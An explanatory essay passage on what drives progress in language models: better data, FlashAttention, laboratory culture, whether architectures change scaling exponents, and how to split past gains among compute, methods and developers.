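The value of better training data is hard to estimate. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a model distilled from Google's BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. But several studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic or imitated data still found very fast progress, so better data may not explain all of the progress.

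If data matters most, it also isn't obvious whether to credit budgets or engineering. Buying examples from experts depends mostly on budget. But Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks most of the gains in pretraining data came from experiments and "schleppy labor", according to MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*. He would count the move from OpenWebText to modern web corpora as algorithmic progress, because researchers made it by testing filters on GPUs. If he is right, the 12.0-fold gain is the strongest quantitative evidence for the engineering view.

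### Faster code with the same arithmetic

The Patel and Han experiment measures training compute in FLOP, as most studies do, so it does not capture engineering that makes each operation faster. The best-known example is FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in *FlashAttention* (2022).

A GPU has a small, fast memory on the processor and a much larger, slower one beside it. Standard attention scores every pair of tokens, writes all the scores to the slow memory, reads them back to apply softmax, and writes out the weights. A text of 32,768 tokens has about 1.07 billion scores. At 16 bits each, they fill 2.1 gigabytes, and a model repeats this calculation many times in every layer. The processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for data.

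FlashAttention works through the text in blocks that fit in the fast memory and never writes out the full set of scores. Softmax seems to need every score at once because the weights have to add up to one. FlashAttention avoids this by keeping the largest score so far, m, and a running total, ℓ, of e^(score − m). When a block contains a larger score, m′, the program multiplies the old total by e^(m − m′) and corrects the partly finished output in the same way.

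The scores in the earlier example were 3 for "letters", 1 for "left" and 0 for "kitchen". If the first block contains "left" and "kitchen", then after that block m = 1 and ℓ = 1 + e^(−1) ≈ 1.37. The second block, which contains "letters", raises the maximum to 3, so the program shrinks the old total to 1.37 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.19 and adds 1 for "letters". The weight on "letters" is 1 / 1.19, or 84%, the same as in ordinary attention.

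During training, the program needs the scores again to work out the corrections. It recalculates them because that is faster than fetching them from slow memory. FlashAttention therefore performs more operations than standard attention, but Dao and colleagues measured speedups of up to 7.6 times for attention in GPT-2. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the usual gain at two to three times. FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length. Many earlier approximate methods were meant to reduce the number of operations, but often ran no faster in practice.

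FlashAttention helps determine how long a text a laboratory can train on and how much training it can do in a month on its chips, but it would look like a small step backwards in a study that counts only FLOP. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the original transformer could in principle handle a text of any length, but that beyond a fairly low limit its memory demands left the processor almost idle. A 2019 change to attention reduced those demands but sacrificed some quality, and later versions recovered most of the loss.

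Engineers have to redo much of this work for each generation of chips. Matrix multiplication is now so fast on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that softmax and data movement can limit overall speed. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, rearranged the calculation and gained an average of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4, the version written for those chips, though one of the four kinds of calculation they tested became slightly slower. Improvements at this stage take deep knowledge of the hardware and a lot of debugging, according to *AVO* (2026), which describes a system that uses AI agents to search for them. A new architecture starts without any of this accumulated code, which was one of the difficulties the Chinese company MiniMax faced when it tried to replace attention.

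The FlashAttention code is public, so it speeds up the whole field but can't explain why one laboratory gets ahead of another with similar chips. On the engineering view, that lead has to come from culture and from skills that companies keep to themselves.

### Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google invented the transformer, and it had its own AI chips and many of the field's best researchers. But OpenAI showed what a very large transformer could do, with GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022. If ideas or hardware set the pace of AI progress, Google should have done this first.

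David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI before he moved to Google, told the Latent Space podcast in 2024 that the way Google shared out its chips made giant training runs hard to start. He said researchers there received credits to spend on computing time, and anyone who wanted to start such a run had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work, while OpenAI concentrated its resources on a few large bets. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford in December 2025 that the company had invested too little in scaling the transformer and had been afraid to release chatbots because they produce foolish answers.

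Both men knew the companies from the inside, but they were explaining the outcome in hindsight, and Luan had worked for the winning side. Google did scale transformers. Its T5 model, released in 2019, had 11 billion parameters when OpenAI's largest model had 1.5 billion. But T5 was trained to turn one text into another, while OpenAI's models were trained to continue a text. OpenAI may have won because it chose the better objective, which is closer to an idea than to engineering practice.

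The explanation may also be commercial, since Google had a search business and a reputation to protect and OpenAI did not. Brin also mentioned OpenAI's people, including Sutskever, who had left Google, so a few individuals may have mattered more than either company's institutions.

Meta is the usual example of a company with plenty of chips that fell behind. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training that version took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which used 37 billion parameters for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat the Meta model on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training compute.

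Part of this gap comes from architecture, since V3 was a mixture-of-experts model while Llama 3.1 used its whole network for every token. But the mixture-of-experts design was public and had been among the most successful designs in Narang's experiment. Meta adopted it for Llama 4 in 2025, and that model still disappointed many developers, which suggests that knowing about the design was not enough.

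LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when Llama 4 came out, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the model's results a little by using different versions for different benchmarks. He also said managers under pressure to move quickly had chosen safe, proven methods over his researchers' new ideas. The complaint about dishonest measurement fits the engineering view, but the one about managers fits the view that ideas are the bottleneck just as well. LeCun had also left Meta by then to work on a rival approach.

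Meta cannot use all its chips for language models, because it also needs chips to rank posts and choose advertisements. Researchers have tried to estimate how efficiently each developer uses its compute, but even a reliable estimate would reflect private data, staff and luck as well as culture.

Greenblatt, quoted by MBI Deep Dives, thinks laboratories could probably have got interesting results in mathematics by training GPT-3 to reason in steps, years before anyone did so successfully. In his view, the main obstacle was getting many small details right. But nobody has run that experiment on GPT-3, and his account doesn't show whether a better-organised laboratory would have found the details sooner.

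The case for culture therefore rests on a few companies that differed in many ways at once, and on recollections from people with reasons to favour one version. People can also argue in a circle, crediting a company with a good culture because it succeeded and then using the culture to explain the success. Google had rejoined the leaders by 2025 with much the same chips and a reorganised research division, which could fit a cultural explanation, but it had also raised its spending enormously. Elon Musk's company xAI is harder to explain by culture, because it was only two years old when it released Grok 4 and came close to the leaders mainly by building a very large cluster very quickly. However, it had hired experienced researchers from older laboratories, who may have brought good engineering habits with them.

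## Whether architecture changes the rate of improvement or only the starting point

Suppose a new architecture needs half as much compute as the old one to reach a given loss in a small test. If it still needs half as much at a million times the scale, a laboratory using the old design can catch up by buying twice as many chips. If the advantage instead grows from twofold in the small test to a hundredfold at the frontier, few laboratories could afford enough chips to catch up. Much of the disagreement between people who think architectures are replaceable and people who think the lack of one idea can stall the field is about which of these happens.

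Researchers agree that a better architecture can lower the coefficient a in the scaling law L(C) = E + a · C^(−b), but they disagree about whether it can also raise the exponent b.

### What a difference in exponents does

Let the old method have coefficient a₁ and exponent b₁, let the new one have a₂ and b₂, and assume that both approach the same floor E. An old model trained with compute C matches a new model trained with C / f(C), where f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. The two models are then equally far above the floor:

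a₁ · C^(−b₁) = a₂ · (C / f(C))^(−b₂)

Solving for f(C) gives

f(C) = (a₁/a₂)^(1/b₂) · C^(1 − b₁/b₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b₂ is larger, the gain grows whenever compute does. With b₁ = 0.08 and b₂ = 0.10, for example, the power is 0.2, so every 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies the gain by ten. At fivefold annual growth, that takes about seven years. (C here is the old method's budget. Measured against the new method's budget, the power is b₂/b₁ − 1, or 0.25, and the gain grows a little faster.)

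A constant gain can still be valuable. With an exponent of 0.10, lowering the coefficient by 5% has the same effect as using about 1.7 times as much compute. But a laboratory without the better design can catch up by increasing its compute 1.7-fold once, and then stay level by growing its compute at the same rate as its competitors.

### Designs that only shift the curve

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu used about 50 years of GPU time to measure how error falls as training data grows (*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, 2017). They trained language models on between 0.1% and 40% of a billion-word corpus and picked the best model size for each amount of text. LSTMs and recurrent highway networks process words quite differently, but their error fell at almost exactly the same rate, with a power-law exponent of 0.0656. Two speech recognition systems also shared an exponent,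 although only one used attention to produce its output. In a model that predicted text one character at a time, switching from an older optimizer to Adam lowered the error curve by about 5% but did little to its slope.

Hestness and colleagues wrote that they had "yet to find factors that affect the power-law exponent". They also noted how valuable such a factor would be, since with an exponent of 0.0656, halving a language model's loss takes about 39,000 times as much text. They advised comparing architectures on small datasets, because a design that wins there should keep the same relative advantage on large ones.

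That advice is safe only if the exponents really are equal, and the experiment covered a narrow range of designs. The language models were all recurrent, both speech systems contained LSTM layers, and none of the models was a transformer. Hestness and colleagues also increased the amount of text rather than compute, so their exponents aren't directly comparable with those from later studies.

A recent theory offers a reason why exponents might stay fixed. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, write the loss of a language model as

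L = L₀ + c₁/D^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

where L₀ is the floor, D is the number of training tokens, m is the network's width (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) and ℓ is its number of layers. Each term has its own explanation. Softmax makes the corrections shrink as the model's predictions become more confident, so training slows down in a predictable way. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and a wider one lets them interfere less. And the layers make similar small corrections, so their errors average out as layers are added.

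The number of parameters, N, is proportional to m²ℓ. If width and depth grow together, both are proportional to N^(1/3), so loss falls at the same rate with model size as with data. Splitting a compute budget evenly between the two makes the gap above the floor proportional to C^(−1/6). On this theory, architecture and data affect only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃. These still matter a great deal, because with an exponent of 1/6, cutting the overall coefficient by 10% reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.9.

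Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs more testing. The formula fits published results from several model families well, but all of them are transformers, so the fit can't show whether an LSTM would follow the same law. Under the theory, the exponent would also change if successive layers worked like small steps of one smooth calculation instead of averaging out each other's errors, because the depth term would then fall with the cube of ℓ.

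### The switch that seems to have changed the slope

Gundlach and colleagues made the comparison that Hestness and colleagues had left out. They trained three kinds of language model on the same text: a small modern transformer, an LSTM, and a "retro" transformer with four later improvements undone. Those improvements were to the activation function, the type and position of the normalization step, how the network represents word order, and the learning-rate schedule. For each kind of model, they varied the size, tuned the learning rate and fitted a scaling law with the floor fixed at 1.9.

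The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5 above it, so the modern transformer's gain grew by a factor of 3.7. This matches the formula closely. The power of C is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28, and the LSTM's compute rises about a hundredfold between those two levels, which gives a factor of 100^0.28, or 3.6.

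If compute grows fivefold a year, the modern transformer would take 4.6 years to halve the gap between its loss and the floor, and the LSTM would take 6.4 years. The difference in loss between them hardly changes on the fitted curves, where the LSTM is 0.56 worse at both 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. But because both curves flatten, the extra compute the LSTM would need to match the transformer rises over that range from about fifteenfold to more than a thousandfold. If the curves also held for tiny models, they would cross near 10¹³ FLOP. Below that the LSTM would have the lower loss, so a laboratory that followed the advice to test on small datasets might have kept the LSTM if its tests were too small.

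The later improvements to the transformer contributed much less. When the team tested changes one at a time, moving the normalization step gave the largest gain, a factor of 1.87, while changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. These gains also overlapped. At the higher of the two loss levels, multiplying the separate estimates for every change since the LSTM gives a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a *Model T* engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a *Model T*. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each new part contributed.

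They then extended the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, partly to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Their reconstruction reaches 3,360-fold:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text (Kaplan to Chinchilla) | 3.7 | 16% |
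| Everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two gains grow with compute and together make up 88% of the total. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the improvements combined might give only about a 20-fold gain. A university group training small models therefore gained much less from a decade of research than a frontier laboratory did.

### Progress relative to what?

When gains depend on scale, the measured pace of "algorithmic progress" depends on which older method a researcher chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a laboratory that invents nothing new and trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget. The compute-equivalent gain of its models rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer.

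Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 63% measures how quickly an LSTM would fall behind as compute budgets grow, not how quickly researchers are finding new ideas. Someone who used it to forecast discoveries would mistake growth in compute for growth in knowledge. If budgets stopped rising, this kind of progress would stop, even if researchers worked as hard as before.

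The example gives some support to both the economic and architectural positions. The laboratory's efficiency grew because it spent more, but if it had used an LSTM, the same chips would have produced none of the 63% gain.

### How far to trust the LSTM result

All of this depends on a small difference between two exponents, measured in very small models. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The 2023 budget is about 65,000 times larger. With the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold if the true difference between the exponents is up to 25% smaller or larger than the estimate. Across that range, though, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

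Poor tuning could also make an LSTM's curve too shallow. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes and took most other settings from Melis and colleagues, who had tuned their LSTMs far more thoroughly. In checks by Gundlach's group, removing dropout lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and two layers did worse than one at every size. But the group found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, which have never had the years of scaling research that transformers have had. They acknowledge that a more extensive search might improve the exponent.

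The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which could bias the result either way. Kaplan and colleagues had found that transformers use long contexts better than LSTMs do, so short texts may hide part of the transformer's advantage. But the LSTM's settings limited each training correction to the previous 32 tokens, so it may have had trouble learning connections that the transformer could learn easily.

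In the speech study that Gwern cited, transformers also had a better exponent than LSTMs, so the transformer probably improves faster with compute than an LSTM trained in the ordinary way. The 352-fold figure is much less certain, and building a forecast on it would be a mistake.

### Replacing most of the attention layers

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Ai2, is the most careful test of whether the same thing is happening with the designs that might replace the transformer. It started from Ai2's Olmo 3 transformer, in which three-quarters of the attention layers cover only a limited window of earlier text. It replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that builds on the self-correcting memory Schlag and colleagues proposed. Every fourth layer kept full attention.

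They trained this hybrid, which has about 7 billion parameters, on up to 6 trillion tokens and compared it with Ai2's existing Olmo 3 transformer of similar size. The hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer, so the transformer needed about 1.5 and 2 times as many tokens, respectively. At the end of the main training stage, the hybrid did slightly worse on programming and general question answering, but it overtook the transformer on both after further training on selected data.

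To find out whether the advantage would grow, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models of both designs, and of a version with no attention at all, at seven sizes up to a billion parameters. They used the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

which has separate exponents for model size and data. When they let all five values vary, they couldn't distinguish the architectures' exponents statistically. The best estimates actually give the hybrid a slightly lower exponent for compute, 0.111 against 0.115 (combining the two exponents as αβ/(α + β)).

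They then set both exponents to 0.22 for every design and fitted only the other three values. The data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to match the hybrid at any scale.

This doesn't prove that the exponents are equal, because the intervals were wide enough to hide a modest difference and the comparison of coefficients assumes equal exponents. Merrill and colleagues project that the hybrid's savings will grow from 1.3-fold at a billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion. That projection is uncertain because it uses the fit in which everything varies. At 10²² FLOP, that fit puts the hybrid's loss 0.042 below the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 below to 0.06 above.

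Merrill and colleagues propose a reason why a better design might shift the curve without changing its slope. They treat language modelling as a huge collection of separate tasks, which a model learns roughly in order from most to least common. How fast loss falls then depends on how quickly the tasks become rarer, which is a property of the text. The architecture determines which tasks the model can carry out exactly. Transformers have trouble keeping track of something that changes many times, such as a variable that a program keeps updating, while linear attention has trouble looking up one entry in a long list. A hybrid of the two can do both. A model that can't carry out a task exactly has to memorize cases, which takes more data or parameters. This raises the coefficients but doesn't change the exponents.

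If the model can never fully learn such a task, the floor also rises, but the data show no clear sign of this for transformers.

The theory assumes that the tasks an architecture can't handle are spread evenly among common and rare ones. If they were concentrated among the rare ones, a weak architecture would fall further behind as it learned rarer tasks, and its fitted exponent could be lower. That might describe the LSTM, because a memory of fixed length could be good enough for most of the common patterns in a sentence but fail on rarer ones that span a whole document. Nobody has tested this. In Merrill and colleagues' own results, a version of Gated DeltaNet that is supposed to be worse at tracking changes scaled almost as well as the full version, which doesn't fit the theory well.

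### Growing a transformer during training

In September 2026, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues from New York University and the company Q Labs reported that fairly simple changes to a transformer can improve its scaling exponent. Their paper, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, divides the network's layers into a beginning, a core and an end. A looped transformer passes its data through the same core several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. To grow the network during training, they started with two passes through the core and switched to four partway through.

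In the best version, each pass has its own parameters. At the switch, the program copies the trained core and trains the copies separately. Between passes, it rescales the network's internal numbers and adds back the output of the beginning layers. Chen and colleagues call this step a boundary operator.

At 10¹⁸ FLOP, a standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the grown model. At 10²⁰ FLOP it needed 1.55 times as much. The fitted exponents were 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the grown one. Because the team trained many variants, it could separate the causes:

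| Change | Gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary operator alone, compared with a standard transformer | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Growth, compared with the same model at a fixed two passes | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| Separate parameters for each pass, compared with shared ones | 1.08 | 1.06 |

The boundary operator and growing the model both helped more at larger scale, but giving each pass its own parameters did not, so looping itself doesn't improve the scaling exponent. Looping is an efficient way to grow a model, but when the model doesn't grow, sharing parameters across passes carries a roughly constant penalty of 6 to 8%.

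Chen and colleagues think the reason is that deep transformers waste layers. Later layers often change the prediction very little, and early in training the network can't yet use all its depth. Since larger budgets call for deeper networks, the waste would grow with compute. In one comparison at 10²⁰ FLOP between two models with the same number of layers, the prediction kept changing up to layer 24 with the boundary operator, but only up to layer 20 without it. The operator's advantage stopped growing when the team made models wider without making them deeper, which also fits this explanation.

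They tested the forecast by training a grown model of 7.4 billion parameters with eight times the compute of the largest run in their fits. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. This is a better check than most extrapolations get, but it tests only the curve for grown models. They didn't train a standard transformer with the same compute, so the reported 1.8-fold advantage is relative to an extrapolated curve. Their projection of a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ FLOP extrapolates both curves much further.

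*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, found a similar pattern in mixture-of-experts models that passed data twice through the middle half of their layers. The team made the looped network narrower and gave it more experts, so that it roughly matched the unlooped one in parameters, operations per token and memory needs. Looping saved between 6.8% and 18.0% of training compute, and the saving grew with compute over the range the team fitted. At 10²¹ FLOP it was 14.7%, or about a 1.17-fold gain in compute efficiency.

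### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a difference. The formula for f(C) puts the results on one scale:

| Old and new design | Exponents | Growth in the gain when compute rises 100,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and modern transformer | 0.067 and 0.093 | 25-fold |
| Retro and modern transformer | 0.089 and 0.093 | 1.6-fold |
| Standard and grown transformer | 0.1113 and 0.1168 | 1.7-fold |

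Gundlach and colleagues treat the retro and modern transformers as having essentially the same exponent, but Chen and colleagues say that architecture changed the exponent when the relative difference was almost the same size. Chen and colleagues tuned their models much more thoroughly, so they have more reason to believe that a 5% gap is real. Both gaps are much smaller than the one between the LSTM and the transformer. The results of Hestness and colleagues are consistent with this, since they compared recurrent networks with one another and could easily have missed a small difference.

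Tuning explains some of the rest. When Chen and colleagues trained the model with the boundary operator with settings chosen for the standard transformer, it was still better, but its advantage no longer grew. Poor tuning can also exaggerate a new design's advantage. The standard transformer needed the largest reductions in learning rate as it grew, so when the team kept every design's settings the same at all sizes, the looped and grown models looked even better than they were. Comparing slopes requires tuning each design at several scales, which is expensive, and few of the studies that reported equal exponents did this.

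The studies also make different assumptions about the floor. Gundlach and colleagues and Chen and colleagues give all their designs the same floor, so an advantage that grows with scale has to appear as a better exponent. Merrill and colleagues fix the exponents, so the same advantage can appear only as lower coefficients or a lower floor. The curves look much the same over the two or three orders of magnitude these experiments cover. They diverge at larger scales, because an old design with a worse exponent can in principle catch up with enormously more compute, while one with a higher floor never can.

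The conflict with Liu and Gore is harder to resolve. If they are right that generic features of transformers fix the exponent, the growing gains that Chen and colleagues measured should level off at larger scales. Or Chen and colleagues may have found the exception that the theory allows, since their changes affect how layers build on one another. The absolute values of fitted exponents can't settle the question, because they vary with the text and how it is split into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found an exponent of 0.093 for transformers and note that Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.154.

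If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the projected 2.7-fold gain from growing a transformer equals about seven months of that growth, and the hybrid's twofold saving on MMLU about five. A laboratory without either could catch up by waiting or spending more. The 352-fold gain from the early transformer equals a little more than three and a half years, a long delay but not a permanent one. However, this conversion assumes investors would have kept paying for fivefold growth even though each increase would have produced less improvement with LSTMs.

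## How past gains divide among compute, methods and developers

When a new design works better with more compute, its share of the credit for progress depends on the order in which somebody counts the changes. Take four invented test scores:

| | Little compute | Much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 10 | 25 |
| New design | 20 | 60 |

A laboratory that moves from the old design with little compute to the new design with much compute raises its score from 10 to 60. The design's share of this 50-point gain depends on which change the laboratory counts first. With little compute, the new design raises the score from 10 to 20, so counting the design first credits it with 10 points (20%) and compute with the other 40. With the old design, the added compute raises the score from 10 to 25, so counting compute first credits it with 15 points and the design with the other 35 (70%).

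Researchers often divide the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The design adds 10 points in one order and 35 in the other, so its share is (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5 points. Compute adds 40 and 15, so its share is (40 + 15) / 2 = 27.5.

The design alone would have added 10 points and compute alone 15. The other 25 appeared only because the laboratory had both, and the Shapley rule splits them equally between the two factors. Changing the design would therefore add 10 points at a laboratory with little compute or 35 at one with much, not the average of 22.5. The size of the joint part also depends on whether gains are measured in points or ratios. In ratios, the design doubles the score and compute multiplies it by 2.5, which would take it from 10 to 50, so only the rise from 50 to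 60 needs both.

Filling in all four cells takes an experiment. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes one on SAT solvers, programs that try to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. A team ran 2019 solvers on hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 hardware. The two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so better software had helped about as much as better hardware. For language models, researchers have to estimate the cell that pairs the old design with a lot of compute, because nobody has spent a frontier budget on an LSTM.

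The compute-equivalent gain can be measured in two ways. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, points out that the extra compute old methods need to match new ones may differ from the compute new methods save when matching old ones. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, the two measures differ about tenfold at 10²² FLOP. An LSTM would need roughly 3,000 times that much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²² FLOP, while a transformer would need about 1/350 of 10²² FLOP to match an LSTM trained with the full amount.

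### A halving every eight months

The best-known estimate of progress in methods comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, and let both go further each year:

L = A / (N · e^(gY))^α + B / (D · e^(hY))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and Y is the number of years since a starting date. The rates g and h measure how quickly better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. A later model therefore performs as if it were larger and had trained on more text.

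The fit implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year compounds to about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though later papers usually quote the total for 2012 to 2023. Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so it accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues warned that they had never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models. Gundlach and colleagues could later account for less than 100-fold of the estimated gain in small models.

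Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, which attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement to compute and 5% to 40% to methods. Compute accounted for 93% of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Extra parameters alone accounted for 79% between an LSTM from 2016 and that early transformer. The formula lets methods improve only at a steady rate, so it gives a change of architecture no more credit than any other two years of work. This explains the 79% figure, which looks odd for the two years in which the transformer appeared.

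In a separate fit, Ho and colleagues allowed transformers a one-time advantage and estimated it at 7.2-fold, about a fifth of the total gain from methods on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the share from the same switch at 72%. Much of the difference comes from Ho and colleagues' assumption that transformers reduce loss by the same percentage at every scale, which meant their fit could not detect a gain that depends on scale. They also tried formulas in which the scaling exponents changed over time. These fitted almost as well, so they could not tell from the data which kind of progress had occurred.

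### When some laboratories are better than others

The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how this assumption can bias estimates of progress. If laboratories with better methods also train on more text, their models do well for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole advantage to the text. It therefore overstates the effect of extra text, so a year's improvement in methods appears equivalent to a smaller increase in text than it really is, and the estimate of progress is too low.

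The bias could just as easily be in the opposite direction. A laboratory with better methods may already have the best product and see no reason to pay for a larger training run, while a rival with weaker methods does a larger run to compensate. Extra training text would then seem less useful than it is, and methods would seem to improve faster than they do.

One comparison suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. The exponent for data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, but about 0.04 in their fit. As a first pass, Whitfill infers that they overstated the rate about ninefold. Applied to the whole estimate, that correction would lengthen the halving time from eight months to six years. But Ho and colleagues had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data, and Whitfill agrees that the two results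 could differ for many reasons. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether a moderate correlation was positive or negative.

Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. He nevertheless raised his best guess to about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Unlike the old figure, the new one includes the later stages of training, in which models learn to follow instructions and to reason. Ho writes that his estimate is rough and might change from day to day.

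*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models of similar ability and found annual savings in compute from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, by a method it describes as quite unreliable. Ho shows how such comparisons go wrong with the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. Extended over a year, that would be a 5¹²-fold gain, or about 240 million-fold.

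Ho also doubts that new algorithms could explain his own estimate of 10-fold a year. At that rate, methods would have improved a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not so different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains account for much of the total. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got a lower rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. But the pooled estimate gives most weight to the cost of running models, which can fall faster or more slowly than the cost of training them.

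Estimates of how fast methods improve vary too widely to support any particular split. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. Methods then account for 30% of the growth in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, if they improve twofold a year, and 71% if they improve 50-fold.

### 809 models and their makers

MIT FutureTech's figure of 80 to 90% for the role of scale comes from a study that does let developers differ. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. They fitted

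log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Predicting the log-odds of a score y, ln(y / (1 − y)), keeps the predicted score between 0% and 100%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period term covers improvements that the whole field shares. The developer term covers whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others with the same compute, such as private data or good engineering. The remainder is specific to each model.

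Dividing any term by 0.79 converts it into tenfold increases in compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, so shared progress was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much compute. The other terms convert in the same way:

| Difference | Equivalent in compute |
|---|---|
| Shared progress, from the first period to the last | 7.5-fold |
| Most efficient developers, compared with small ones | up to 61-fold |
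| A developer's more efficient models, compared with its less efficient ones (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41-fold |
| Actual growth in the top model's compute | about 5,000-fold |

The first three factors look large partly because scores rise slowly with compute. The 41-fold spread within companies, for example, corresponds to exam scores of about 35% and 65%.

That spread weakens the case for explaining success by company culture, since the same company can apparently produce both very efficient and very inefficient models. But the remainder also includes errors in the compute figures, and some models may do badly on this exam because their developers trained them for something else. Hundreds of the 809 models are modified versions of the same base models, so they are not independent tests of how well developers train models.

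Across the whole sample, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Developers explain about 14%, and 47% is unexplained. The 80 to 90% figure instead measures how much of the best model's score, in log-odds, comes from its compute. Mertens and colleagues put that share at 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model in the last.

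The analysis also breaks down the improvement between the two models, from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. More compute contributed +2.9, which could account for the entire improvement on its own. Shared progress contributed +0.7 and the change of developer +0.3. The model-specific remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute and developer.

### Why small models look different

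The same regression divides the gains very differently for small models. In January 2023, the smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on the exam was Google's Flan-UL2, which took about 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. Shared progress contributed +0.7 to the change in score and the developer +0.8, while the reduction in compute contributed −1.4. With small developers included, the reduction in compute was almost 8,000-fold.

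These results are compatible because they measure different things. At the frontier, companies spent as much as they could to get the highest score, so compute grew 5,000-fold and outweighed a 7.5-fold gain in shared methods. The comparison of small models measures the least compute needed to reach nearly the same score. If that amount falls, something other than compute must have improved.

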